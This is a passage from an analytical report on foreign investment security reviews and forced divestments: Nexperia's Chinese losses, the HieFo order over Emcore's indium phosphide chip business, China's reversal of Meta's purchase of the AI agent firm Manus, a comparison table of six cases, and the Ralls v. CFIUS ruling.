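Nexperia did not publish its 2025 results until almost eleven months after the year ended. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the loss of five Chinese subsidiaries led to $1.18 billion of one-off losses, more than half of the year's revenue of $2.04 billion. Much of this was an accounting write-down rather than cash spent, and the remaining business was still profitable. But Nexperia also lost factories, and it is now paying to replace their capacity.

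Wingtech suffered too, losing 8.7 billion yuan in 2025, partly because it no longer controlled Nexperia. Its shares fell by more than 70 percent during 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Such losses give an owner a strong reason to keep fighting, even if they don't much worry a government that thinks the owner is dangerous. A bidder that loses a deal before it closes has much less to recover. Grand Chip never bought any Aixtron shares, and Broadcom gave up on Qualcomm within two days of the president's order.

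Acting late explains only part of the damage. A Nexperia with a Dutch owner might also have packaged most of its chips in Dongguan, and China could have stopped those exports in another dispute. But China would have had no Chinese shareholder to defend, and the Dongguan managers would have had no powerful owner to side with against headquarters in Nijmegen. Wingtech's years of ownership probably turned an ordinary dependence on Chinese factories into a fight over who ran them.

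Newport was much easier to separate because it was a single site under British law, and a buyer with its own customers wanted it. The delay still mattered, because selling the factory could not recover any know-how Nexperia might have taken while running it. Nexperia ran the factory for two years and eight months, about half of that time after ministers had declared its ownership a security risk. The British government has not publicly accused the company of taking any know-how during that period.

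It is harder to judge whether the Dutch intervention succeeded. If Zhang was about to strip the European business, as his fellow directors feared, the court probably kept the Netherlands from losing factories and expertise. The investigation may show how real that danger was. The minister acted to keep production and knowledge from moving to China, but a separate Nexperia now operates there under Wingtech's control, with its own supply of wafers.

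## Emcore and HieFo, 2026: reversing a $2.9 million asset sale

On January 2, 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo Corporation, a young company in Alhambra, California, to give up a chip business it had bought 20 months earlier for $2.92 million. The seller, Emcore, had been closing the business down. HieFo was organized in Delaware, but a Chinese citizen controlled it, and the parties had not reported the purchase to CFIUS. As at Newport, the government acted after the buyer had taken over, but this time an acceptable owner, the American chip company Semtech, bought HieFo only 60 days after the order.

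### The business Emcore was closing

Emcore makes navigation equipment for aerospace and defense customers. In April 2023 it told its chips unit's customers that it expected to close the unit and that they could place final orders, according to the sale contract (Emcore, 2024). The company was also short of money. The day before the sale, new lenders took over its loans and agreed not to demand repayment until the end of May 2024, but they charged 12 percent interest and required Emcore to cut costs.

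HieFo bought the unit's designs, contracts, inventory and equipment, including the machinery for making indium phosphide wafers. It also took over about $3.3 million of final orders, which was more than the purchase price, although it still had to fill them. Emcore told US securities regulators that the parties signed and closed the deal on the same day, April 30, 2024, which left CFIUS no time to intervene before it closed.

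HieFo rented space at Emcore's Alhambra site and hired the original scientists, engineers and operations team. It restarted production on August 23, according to HieFo (2024).

### What indium phosphide chips do

Indium phosphide is a compound semiconductor, like the gallium nitride in the Aixtron case. Unlike silicon, it emits light efficiently when a current passes through it, and the light has infrared wavelengths that travel well through glass fiber. Data centers use it in transceivers, the modules at each end of an optical cable. A laser in one module turns an electrical signal into light, and the module at the other end turns the light back into an electrical signal.

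According to Semtech (2026), HieFo's two main products are a laser for simpler transceivers and the gain chip, the light-emitting part of a tunable laser. The simpler transceivers send data by varying the brightness of the light. Coherent transceivers use tunable lasers and encode data in the phase of the light wave as well as its strength, so a single fiber can carry more data over a longer distance.

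The link to defense is less direct. Emcore supplied the military, but it kept the assets it used mainly for navigation, and the Treasury's statement does not mention a military use for the chips. Linklaters' *Lessons from recent decisions by US foreign investment authorities* says CFIUS probably also considered a reported new use of indium phosphide in quantum computing. HieFo's lease initially gave it only part of one of its two buildings, so it may have worked next to a defense supplier, but the Treasury did not list this as a concern either.

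### Why a Delaware company counted as foreign

Genzao Zhang and Harry Moore founded HieFo, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation To Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip And Wafer* (2026). Zhang had been Emcore's vice president of engineering. Trump's order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, describes the company as "controlled by a citizen of the People's Republic of China" without naming anyone. That citizen is most likely Zhang, since Debevoise & Plimpton's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) describes HieFo as co-founded and led by a Chinese citizen.

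That control made HieFo a foreign person despite its Delaware registration. The Treasury's regulations treat anyone who is not a US national as foreign, including permanent residents, so a long career at an American company makes no difference. The government has not said whether the citizen controlled HieFo through shares, votes or an executive position.

Neither the order nor the Treasury's statement mentions Chinese state money, which was one of the stated reasons in the Lattice case. The government has not published its evidence against HieFo, so outsiders cannot tell whether CFIUS relied mainly on citizenship or knew of particular ties to China.

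In the sale contract, HieFo declared that it was a "U.S. Person" under sanctions and export control laws. That was probably correct, because those laws generally treat a company organized in the United States as American. But the same company can be foreign under Section 721, so a buyer could easily misjudge its position.

Emcore also stated in the contract that the business did not develop or make any "critical technologies", the category that can trigger a mandatory filing. Linklaters concludes from that statement that the parties did not have to file before closing. But the clause did not protect HieFo from a later review. HieFo could have avoided one only by filing voluntarily and winning clearance.

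Linklaters argues that the parties should have learned from earlier blocked deals, especially Aixtron, which also involved compound semiconductors. That is a fair warning about the risk, but it may be harsh on founders who were taking over a business that one of them had helped run, and who may not have thought of themselves as foreign investors.

### How CFIUS found the deal

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* says HieFo filed only after the CFIUS team that looks for unreported deals had investigated the purchase. The statement does not say what led the team to HieFo. Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm’s Divestment of EMCORE Corporation’s Digital Chips Business* (2026) says such cases can come from public or classified reporting, referrals from other agencies, or tips.

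Emcore announced the sale on May 2, 2024, and HieFo publicized the restart of the factory that August. But HieFo called itself a "US-based manufacturer", so CFIUS still had to find out who controlled it.

The government has not published the date of the first inquiry. Emcore's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* says that both Emcore Corporation and its successor, Emcore LLC, cooperated with the review. Emcore became an LLC some time after Velocity One bought it in February 2025, so CFIUS had probably contacted the company by early or mid-2025.

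Emcore also says that HieFo could not resolve CFIUS's concerns about its ownership and control. Emcore had an interest in distancing itself from the buyer, but the order supports its account. The sections that ban ownership and require divestment exempt the US nationals who sat on HieFo's board on November 26, 2025, so the government evidently did not regard everyone at the company as a problem.

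### A low price and an asset purchase

Section 721 has no minimum deal size. Paul, Weiss' *Order requires Chinese acquirer to divest from US technology company* warns that CFIUS may take an interest in small asset purchases, including sales out of bankruptcy, if they could give the buyer access to sensitive capabilities. Companies in trouble often sell technology cheaply because they need cash or want to stop paying to run a factory. The $2.92 million price reflected Emcore's eagerness to leave the business and was a poor guide to what a competitor or a foreign government could do with the technology.

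HieFo bought no shares in Emcore, which kept its navigation business. The purchase still counted as a takeover because the assets closely resembled the idle factory in the Treasury's example. If HieFo had bought only secondhand machines, CFIUS would have had a much weaker claim to review the deal.

### The two stated risks

The Treasury described one risk as "potential access to EMCORE's intellectual property, proprietary know-how, and expertise". The other was that HieFo might divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States. The Treasury did not allege that either had happened.

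Emcore had been about to end production, so without HieFo there might have been no supply to divert. By 2026, however, the factory was running again and data centers wanted more of its products. The government could therefore compare HieFo's ownership with that of an American company, rather than with a closed factory.

Later events suggest that the supply was worth protecting, even though HieFo's factory was small. In June 2026, Compound Semiconductor's *$50m Chips Act funding for Coherent InP fab expansion* reported that the American company Coherent had signed a letter of intent for up to $50 million of federal money to expand its indium phosphide factory in Texas, which would add the kind of capacity HieFo provided. Nokia agreed to buy a chip factory in Arizona and convert it to indium phosphide, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Nokia expands compound semi footprint*.

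CFIUS could have tried to mitigate the supply risk, for example by requiring HieFo to serve American customers first. Separating HieFo's controller from the know-how would have been much harder, because the company's work was using and improving that know-how.

### What the order required

The order gave HieFo 180 days, until July 1, 2026, to divest everything it had bought from Emcore, wherever it was located. CFIUS could extend that deadline. Until the divestment was complete, HieFo had to follow several other rules:

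- It could not give anyone outside the company access to the assets, the factory or nonpublic technical information without CFIUS's written approval.
- It could not move or sell assets, or reorganize itself, in a way that would obstruct the divestment.
- It had to certify its compliance every week and report its progress towards a sale.
- It had to name any intended buyer to CFIUS and then wait 30 days for a possible objection.
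- It had to let officials inspect its premises and computer systems, copy records and interview staff.

CFIUS could consider whether a buyer was American and whether it had financial, family or employment ties to HieFo. This review made it hard for HieFo's owners to keep informal control by selling to a friend. After the sale, HieFo had to certify that it had transferred or destroyed the related intellectual property, including all copies, and CFIUS could demand an audit at HieFo's expense.

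The interim ban on access exempted HieFo's staff. If the controlling Chinese citizen worked there, as Debevoise & Plimpton's description implies, the order itself let that person keep using the technology until the sale. CFIUS could add conditions, but it does not normally publish them. The exemption was practical, because locking out the people who ran the factory could have stopped production and driven away buyers.

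### The sale to Semtech

On March 3, 2026, Semtech announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash. CFIUS had reviewed the sale and did not object. Given the 30-day waiting period, HieFo had probably found its buyer within a month of the order. The sale closed almost four months before the deadline. HieFo does not appear to have challenged the order in court, whereas the Jupiter Systems divestment was still being litigated in 2026.

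Semtech paid more than 11 times what HieFo had paid Emcore. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because Semtech bought a working company with staff and products, and HieFo has not published what it spent restarting the factory. Still, HieFo's owners probably avoided the heavy loss that a forced sale can cause. Strong demand helped them, but a company with a product nobody wanted might have had to accept whatever a single approved buyer offered.

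The order had prohibited HieFo from owning the Emcore assets, but Semtech bought HieFo itself, so the assets could stay in the same company under a new parent. CFIUS accepted this, which is further evidence that it objected to the person who controlled HieFo. Semtech's chief executive, Hong Hou, once ran Emcore (Semtech, 2024).

### Can a divestment order recover know-how?

Zhang had run engineering at Emcore, and much of HieFo's staff had worked at the same factory, so they can't have learned much about the technology from the purchase. It mainly changed who could decide how their knowledge was used. While Emcore owned its trade secrets, it could forbid employees to share them and sue those who did. The contract transferred the design files, simulation results, test data and process know-how to HieFo, whose controller could then license them or direct the engineers to teach them to others.

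Export controls would have limited such transfers only if they covered the technology. If Emcore was right that the business had no critical technologies, many of the stricter controls probably did not apply. This may help explain why the president found other laws inadequate.

Divestment took that power away. Semtech now controls the secrets and can sue a former employee who misuses them. It also controls the factory and employs the team. Making lasers depends on machine settings and the combined experience of many people, which one departing engineer could not easily rebuild elsewhere.

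Returning the assets to Emcore would have worked less well than selling all of HieFo to Semtech, which kept the staff and equipment together. Emcore had promised not to hire the transferred employees for five years, except those who answered a general job advertisement or had left HieFo at least six months earlier, so it might have received a factory without enough people who knew how to run it.

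But the order could not erase what people already knew, and its published terms do not bar Zhang or anyone else from joining another chip company, in the United States or abroad. An audit may find copied files on HieFo's computers, but it cannot recover any knowledge people shared in conversation during the 20 months before the order. Semtech's announcement does not mention whether HieFo's founders stayed, and it lists keeping employees among the risks of the purchase.

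## Meta and Manus, 2026: China reverses the sale of an AI developer

Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, bought the AI developer Manus in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion. Manus had begun in China and moved to Singapore only months earlier. Four months after the purchase, on April 27, 2026, the Chinese government prohibited it and ordered the companies to undo it. Manus announced on September 1 that it was independent again. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, is now reportedly its largest shareholder. Like the Aixtron and Lattice deals, this was not a hostile bid.

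### What Manus built

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that takes a task from a user, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. When the company released a preview in March 2025, it said the agent could screen résumés, plan trips and analyze stocks, according to Fortune (2025). An agent needs a language model to make its decisions, but the company selling the agent can pay to use another developer's model instead of training its own, and write the software around it.

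Manus relied on other companies' models, though it is unclear how heavily. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* describes a debate at Manus's launch over whether the company had made a technical breakthrough or had cleverly combined existing models and tools. Nobody settled the debate because Manus did not publish full technical details. Manus planned a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, but dropped it in 2025. The move to Singapore gave Manus access to American models and advanced chips, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*.

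Meta therefore bought an agent business rather than a frontier AI lab. Its valuable parts were the software that coordinated the models, the engineers who knew how to make that software reliable, and the customers. By December 2025, Manus had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annualized subscription revenue.

### From Beijing to Singapore

The fullest chronology comes from a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. Engineers at a Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, developed the early version of Manus. The founders set up a Singapore company with the same name around 2023, before releasing the product. In spring 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board. The company then moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore.

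Han (2025) reported in July that Manus was cutting its remaining team in China and had apparently cleared its Chinese social media accounts. Manus also stopped serving Chinese users.

American rules gave companies like Manus a reason to leave China. Since January 2025 the United States has banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required notice of others. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains that investors therefore pressed Chinese startups to close their domestic companies, relocate their engineers and give up the Chinese market. Each step made a startup look less Chinese to American officials, but Chinese officials could see the same steps as an organized removal of technology.

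Fortune (2026) compares Manus with two companies that had tried similar moves. TikTok put its international headquarters in Singapore while facing a possible US ban, and the clothing retailer Shein became a Singaporean company before a planned New York listing, but neither escaped its regulators by doing so.

Accounts differ on what remained of Manus in China. Morgan Lewis says the company had dissolved its original Chinese entity, while the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes a surviving Chinese company that had lost its core business and kept a skeleton staff. China's review law covers investment in China, so a surviving company would give the government a firmer basis for acting. CGTN's version fits better with the questions officials reportedly asked the founders in March 2026 about Manus's Chinese entities.

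### The sale and the inquiry

Meta and Manus reached their agreement in about 10 days, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025), while the first stage alone of a Chinese security review can take 15 working days. The companies never disclosed the price, but most press reports put it at $2 billion or slightly more, and one estimate was $2.5 billion. Meta planned to keep selling Manus as a service and to build it into its own products.

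On January 8, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would work with other agencies to check whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, cross-border data and acquisitions. According to the Chambers analysis, this announcement was not a finding that anyone had broken those rules.

In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's three founders to Beijing. They were Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, who both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to the *Financial Times* account summarized in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders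 from leaving country* (2026) reports that they could still travel within China.

The *Wall Street Journal* described the restriction as guidance, not a formal exit ban. The Commerce Ministry said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter. The legal difference may have meant little to the founders, since ignoring advice from authorities who had just questioned them would have been a large risk. But guidance left them with no published decision to contest.

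None of the American, British or Dutch orders in the earlier cases relied on confining a company's founders. The Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, but in a public ruling that his side could appeal.

### How China's security review works

The NDRC acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021. The NDRC and the Commerce Ministry jointly lead the review system. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a foreign investor must file before investing in defense, or before taking control of a business in another important sector, such as information technology, internet services or "key technologies". Control can mean a majority of the shares, or enough influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. This definition is about as broad as the American one.

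A preliminary review takes up to 15 working days, a general review 30 and a special review 60, which officials can extend. They can clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already closed a prohibited deal, they must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment.

The parties cannot appeal to a court or ask for an administrative review. In the United States, the Ralls ruling at least entitles companies to see the unclassified evidence. Chinese rules let companies consult officials, answer questions and change their deal before a decision, but the NDRC has not disclosed whether Meta or Manus had that opportunity.

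Geopolitechs says that companies often approach Chinese regulators while still designing a deal, then change or drop it if the regulators discourage it. The public record therefore leaves out many of the deals the system stops, as it does with CFIUS. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the Manus case was the first time China had used these rules to order companies to reverse a completed deal.

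Many lawyers had expected China to use export controls instead. Those would have been hard to apply, because China's list of restricted technologies has no entry for AI agents or large language models. The closest entry covers AI interfaces, but the Chambers analysis found that it applied only to technology designed for Chinese and minority languages. Zhou still thinks export controls were a serious concern, since parts of Manus's technology might fall within a restricted category. But O'Melveny points out that export and data rules could not have reversed a change of ownership. China could also have reviewed the deal under competition law, but that would have taken longer and required China to publish its reasons.

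### One sentence about a "project"

The order was a single sentence. The state news agency Xinhua published an English version, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), which says the review office decided "to prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The NDRC gave no reasons and did not identify any company as the target.

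O'Melveny reads the word "project" as a sign that China was looking beyond the Singapore company to the business built in China. The Chambers analysis similarly argues that Manus kept largely the same product, technology and team when it changed its legal owner and country, so the NDRC could treat them as one continuing thing. The analysis also notes that the order does not specify which companies, assets, data or staff belonged to the project.

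The word "project" may mean less than the lawyers suggest. They translate the phrase as a foreign acquisition of "the Manus project", but in Xinhua's version "project" refers to the acquisition and could simply be an official term for the deal. The better evidence of China's reach is that it prohibited one foreign company from owning another, and both complied.

The order does not explain how the law extended that far. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment activity within China that a foreigner carries out "directly or indirectly". The Chambers analysis suggests that the NDRC treated Meta's purchase in Singapore as an indirect investment in a business with Chinese roots. A lawyer quoted by CGTN says that moving a business between companies controlled by the same founder does not exempt its later sale from review.

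This argument is weakest if Manus had really left China. Meta would then have bought a Singapore business with a Chinese past, and the same argument could cover every company founded by Chinese engineers indefinitely. The American claim over Aixtron was narrower, since it rested on a subsidiary and patents in the United States. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, but both had large sales in Europe, whereas Manus had stopped serving China before Meta bought it.

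China could enforce the order whether or not it won that argument. Morgan Lewis lists possible sources of pressure: the buyer's business interests in China, the founders' personal and family ties there, and the target's remaining staff, data and customers. The founders were probably the most important source here. If Meta had refused to comply, it might have kept a company whose chief executive and chief scientist could not return to its offices. China would have had much less leverage if the buyer had no business there and the target's founders had no family or friends there.

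### Security or industrial policy?

Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", as quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). This may well be true under American and Singaporean law. Under Chinese law, it depends on how the NDRC reads "indirectly", and Meta could not challenge that reading in a Chinese court.

The Chinese government reportedly called the acquisition "conspiratorial". CGTN makes the official case more calmly. It argues that Chinese engineers did the early research, so transferring their technology and data affected national interests, and that other countries also look beyond a company's legal structure. That last point is fair, since CFIUS did the same with Canyon Bridge and HieFo.

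*China, Meta, Manus, and the new shape of high-tech geopolitics* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, describes the decision as part of a tit-for-tat between China and the United States. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* calls it a blow to investment and technical exchange between the two countries. Morgan Lewis expects a further problem for startups that move abroad. If China claims authority over such a company, American officials can cite that claim as evidence that the company is still Chinese, and restrict American investment in it. The startup would then have given up its home market while both governments still treated it as Chinese.

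Zhou thinks China was worried about losing AI technology, data and skilled staff to its main rival. These concerns resemble the American ones about Lattice and Emcore. But there is little public evidence of a specific security threat. Manus's originality was disputed, it used other companies' models, and neither the NDRC nor the lawyers who defend its decision have identified a military use. The Chambers analysis, which is sympathetic to the decision, says the decision also protected China's AI industry and served as a warning to other founders.

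Deterrence is the most convincing explanation for such a forceful response. If the sale had stood, other Chinese startups could have followed Manus by moving to Singapore and selling to an American company. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes the order's publication as a deliberate signal that such "China-shedding" would not work. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, says that AI companies may still expand abroad. The two messages are compatible if a company can open offices and find customers overseas but cannot move its whole business there and sell it to an American company.

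### Buying Manus back

Meta had already paid the investors, so reversing the sale meant raising about $2 billion to return the money. The founders first discussed raising about $1 billion from outsiders. By June, three earlier investors, Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, planned to buy the company back. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

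Meta began separating its operations from Manus at the start of June. Fan and Griffin (2026), in *Meta Starts Unwinding Manus Deal by Splitting Operations, Data*, reported that Meta had barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped Meta employees from using Manus for internal work. Meta told employees in an internal memo to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems. Customers could still connect Manus to Instagram and to Meta's advertising software that month.

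On August 11 Manus told users that it would soon be independent and would delete some of their data. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) sets out the procedure:

- The deletion covered data that certain users had generated on or after December 29, 2025, the day Meta acquired the company.
- Affected users had until the morning of August 23, Singapore time, to make a backup.
- Manus deleted the data on August 23 and 24, while those users had no access to their accounts.
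- From August 25 they could restore whatever they had backed up.

Manus said it had to do this to comply with regulations in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name. It also canceled some subscriptions that had begun under Meta's ownership and started issuing partial refunds, according to Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage*. Manus probably wasn't trying to destroy the data, since users could put it back two days later. It may have needed each user's cooperation to transfer records from the Meta period to the new owners, but it has not said so.

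The day after the notice, Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that former investors had bought the company back for $2 billion. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG were among the buyers, according to one person close to Manus, who said Tencent became the largest shareholder by taking over Benchmark's stake. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part. Manus has not published the size of each stake or announced a move back to China. In August it said it kept its data in the United States and Singapore.

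Manus's largest shareholder was an American investor before the sale and is now a Chinese one. Chinese law calls for restoring the earlier situation, but the NDRC evidently did not insist on bringing Benchmark back.

The price also favored the buyers. Manus's annualized revenue had grown from roughly $100 million to between $400 million and $500 million by June, according to WinBuzzer's *Manus Backers Seek Meta Buyback as Revenue Surges* (2026). Meta had paid about 20 times annualized revenue, and the investors bought the company back for four to five times. Revenue multiples usually fall as a company grows, and Manus may lose sales without Meta's support, so it was not necessarily worth four times what Meta paid. Still, Meta seems to have recovered its money but given up most of the gain, because a seller under a government order with few acceptable buyers could not hold out for more.

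Manus (2026) announced on September 1 that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founders. The separation took a little over four months from the order, compared with almost 16 months at Newport. Meta had owned Manus only briefly, and investors who already knew the business were ready to buy it.

### What Meta had already absorbed

Meta had five months with Manus before it set up the data barrier. During that time, Manus's staff moved into Meta's offices in Singapore, and Meta's employees used Manus's agent in their own work. The June memo let these employees keep their Manus projects by moving them to Meta's systems. Keeping these projects doesn't show that Meta kept Manus's source code, because a report or program made with Manus is separate from the software that runs Manus.

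BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* says that under the Chinese rules Meta must return ownership of the technology and remove related products and data from its systems. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in June that Meta had not explained how it would prove to the NDRC that it had done this. The published order contains no procedure for checking compliance, unlike the HieFo order, which provides for certification and audit.

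No public evidence settles whether Meta copied Manus's code, whether it deleted any copies, or how many of Manus's engineers stayed with Meta. The founders returned to the independent company, but Manus has not said how many employees came with them. The NDRC may have received assurances privately.

Under the order, Meta lost a fast-growing product, its customers and the founders' future work. According to BISI, some observers still consider the order largely symbolic because the money and technology had already changed hands. They underrate those losses, but they are probably right that the order could not recover know-how, which the HieFo order could not recover either. Engineers who have seen how Manus divides a task among several models can build something similar without keeping any of its code.

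## What the cases have in common, and how much they can predict

Governments stopped three of the six purchases before the buyer owned the business and reversed the other three. In the table, "days held" is the number of days from the completion of the purchase to the government's order.

| Target and date of order | Buyer | Price | Bid | Days held | Stated risk | Legal tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
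| Aixtron, December 2, 2016 | Grand Chip, a Chinese fund | About €670 million | Friendly | None | Military uses of its technical knowledge | Section 721 | Offer lapsed |
| Lattice, September 13, 2017 | Canyon Bridge, a US-run fund with Chinese state money | $1.3 billion | Friendly | None | Transfer of chip designs; government supply | Section 721 | Merger called off |
| Qualcomm, March 12, 2018 | Broadcom, of Singapore | About $117 billion | Hostile | None | Weaker 5G research; military supply | Section 721 | Offer withdrawn |
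| Newport Wafer Fab, November 16, 2022 | Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner | About £63 million | Friendly | 499 | Compound semiconductor know-how; access to local companies | NSI Act | Sold to Vishay |
| Emcore's chip business, January 2, 2026 | HieFo, a US company under a Chinese citizen's control | $2.92 million | Friendly | 612 | Access to know-how; diverted supply | Section 721 | HieFo sold to Semtech |
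| Manus, April 27, 2026 | Meta, of the United States | About $2 billion (reported) | Friendly | 119 | None given | China's foreign investment security review | Earlier investors bought it back |

In the last three cases, the buyers kept the businesses for some time after the order because someone else had to take them over. Nexperia owned Newport for 975 days in all, and HieFo held the Emcore assets for 672. Manus announced its independence 246 days after Meta bought it.

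The length of the delay depended little on the size of the deal. Britain's new law was not yet fully in force when Nexperia bought Newport, and HieFo did not report its purchase. China announced its inquiry into Manus ten days after Meta's purchase, which had been in the news. The delay can be much longer. Suirui had owned Jupiter Systems, the audiovisual equipment maker, for more than five years when Trump ordered it to sell the company.

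### Who owns the buyer, and what it would learn

Governments looked beyond the company that signed the contract. CFIUS traced Canyon Bridge's money to Chinese state companies and found that one person controlled HieFo. Britain treated the Dutch company Nexperia as Chinese. China looked at the target's past instead, and treated a Singapore company as still partly Chinese.

CFIUS also found that a company on a US list of Chinese military companies held an indirect interest in Suirui, the buyer in the Jupiter case, and could appoint one of Suirui's directors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). A single board seat was therefore part of the case against Suirui. CFIUS has not explained how much the seat mattered, so other buyers cannot use it to work out a safe limit.

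Know-how was a stated concern in the Aixtron, Lattice, Newport and Emcore cases. Supply was also a concern in the Lattice, Emcore and Qualcomm cases, but the spread of know-how is harder to police. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists and engineers whose assessments, according to Kirkland & Ellis, cover how readily a technology can be transferred and what a foreign buyer would learn from access to it.

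China figured in all six cases. Four of the buyers had Chinese owners or Chinese money. Broadcom had neither, as far as is publicly known, but the Treasury feared that Chinese companies would benefit if Broadcom weakened Qualcomm. In the Manus case, China blocked the deal.

Nine of the 11 buyers on the Congressional Research Service's full list of US prohibitions were also Chinese or under Chinese ownership or control. The exceptions were Broadcom and Japan's Nippon Steel. No president has prohibited a purchase by a buyer from the United Arab Emirates, although buyers from that country filed 61 notices with CFIUS between 2023 and 2025. The cases are therefore fairly good evidence about Chinese buyers but weak evidence about others. Only one of the cases, Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm, involved a hostile bid.

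### What a past order is worth

Unlike a court precedent, a presidential order under Section 721 doesn't constrain later presidents, or even the president who signed it. The statute requires findings about the deal under review, and a president does not have to explain why a similar deal went through a year earlier.

Approvals are harder to reverse than prohibitions. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the safe harbor normally prevents the government from reopening it. The government has no comparable duty to maintain a prohibition, so the same buyer can return with better terms if the president is willing to reconsider.

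The orders also contain little reasoning to apply to a new case. When Trump ordered the sale of Jupiter in 2025, he cited only "credible evidence" that Suirui might threaten national security, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Unwinding of 2020 Acquisition* (2025). Obama had used almost the same sentence in 2012 about a company that built wind farms. Both presidents were repeating the words of the statute. Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Treasury statements, letters and lawsuits.

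British and Chinese orders are not much more useful as legal precedents. China allows no appeal, while British courts can review whether a minister acted lawfully. The courts sided with the government in the first two challenges under the NSI Act. Those judgments are precedents, but they mainly concern how far judges should defer to ministers, so a buyer can't use them to work out which technologies are off limits.

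Past cases are still useful evidence of how officials tend to think. Obama and Trump disagreed about a great deal, yet each blocked a Chinese-financed purchase of a semiconductor company within a year of the other. A current policy may be better evidence than either decision, although a president can easily withdraw it. In the America First Investment Policy of February 2025, Trump directed CFIUS to restrict investment from foreign adversaries in strategic sectors and to make investment easier for allies that keep their distance from those adversaries. Kirkland & Ellis expects CFIUS to keep paying attention to AI model developers, among others.

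### Ralls v. CFIUS

The wind farm company, Ralls, won the most important court ruling against CFIUS. Ralls was a Delaware company owned by two Chinese nationals who were executives in the Chinese manufacturing group Sany. In March 2012 Ralls bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, where it planned to use Sany's turbines. The projects were in and around restricted airspace where the US Navy practices bombing.

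Ralls filed with CFIUS that June, after learning that the Defense Department would file if Ralls did not. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the sites. In September Obama gave the company 90 days to sell the projects. Neither CFIUS nor Obama showed Ralls any of the evidence against it.

Ralls sued, and a district court dismissed the case. The judge reasoned that Ralls had bought the projects knowing that a president might object, and that it could have asked for approval first. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in July 2014.

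The government's first defense was the part of Section 721 that bars courts from reviewing the president's actions. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), Judge Henderson wrote for the appeals court that this bar covers the final decision to suspend or prohibit a deal, but not the procedure that led to it. Courts assume they can review constitutional claims unless there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant to prevent it, and she found none.

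The government also argued that national security is a political question that judges should not decide. Henderson agreed that judges could not decide whether Ralls was a threat. But Ralls was asking only to see the evidence and respond to it, and courts often rule on claims of that kind.

Ralls also had to show that it had property at stake, because the Constitution guarantees due process only when the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property. It had already completed its purchase, so it fully owned the projects under Oregon law. The government replied that the risk of a presidential order had made this ownership conditional. Henderson disagreed, and pointed out that CFIUS's own rules let companies file before or after closing.

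She concluded that CFIUS must tell a company what action it proposes, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company respond before the president decides. She took this standard from earlier cases about groups the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations. Classified evidence can stay secret, even if it matters most.

Ralls won in court but did not get its wind farms back. A judge ordered CFIUS to disclose the unclassified material and reconsider its recommendation, but left Obama's order in place while it did so, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The judge also refused to let Ralls sell assets worth $6 million for $50,000. A 2015 settlement still required Ralls to sell but let it choose the buyer. fDi Intelligence, a magazine about foreign investment, reported that Ralls chose an Atlanta physician of Chinese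 origin. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests that each side settled to keep what it had already won.

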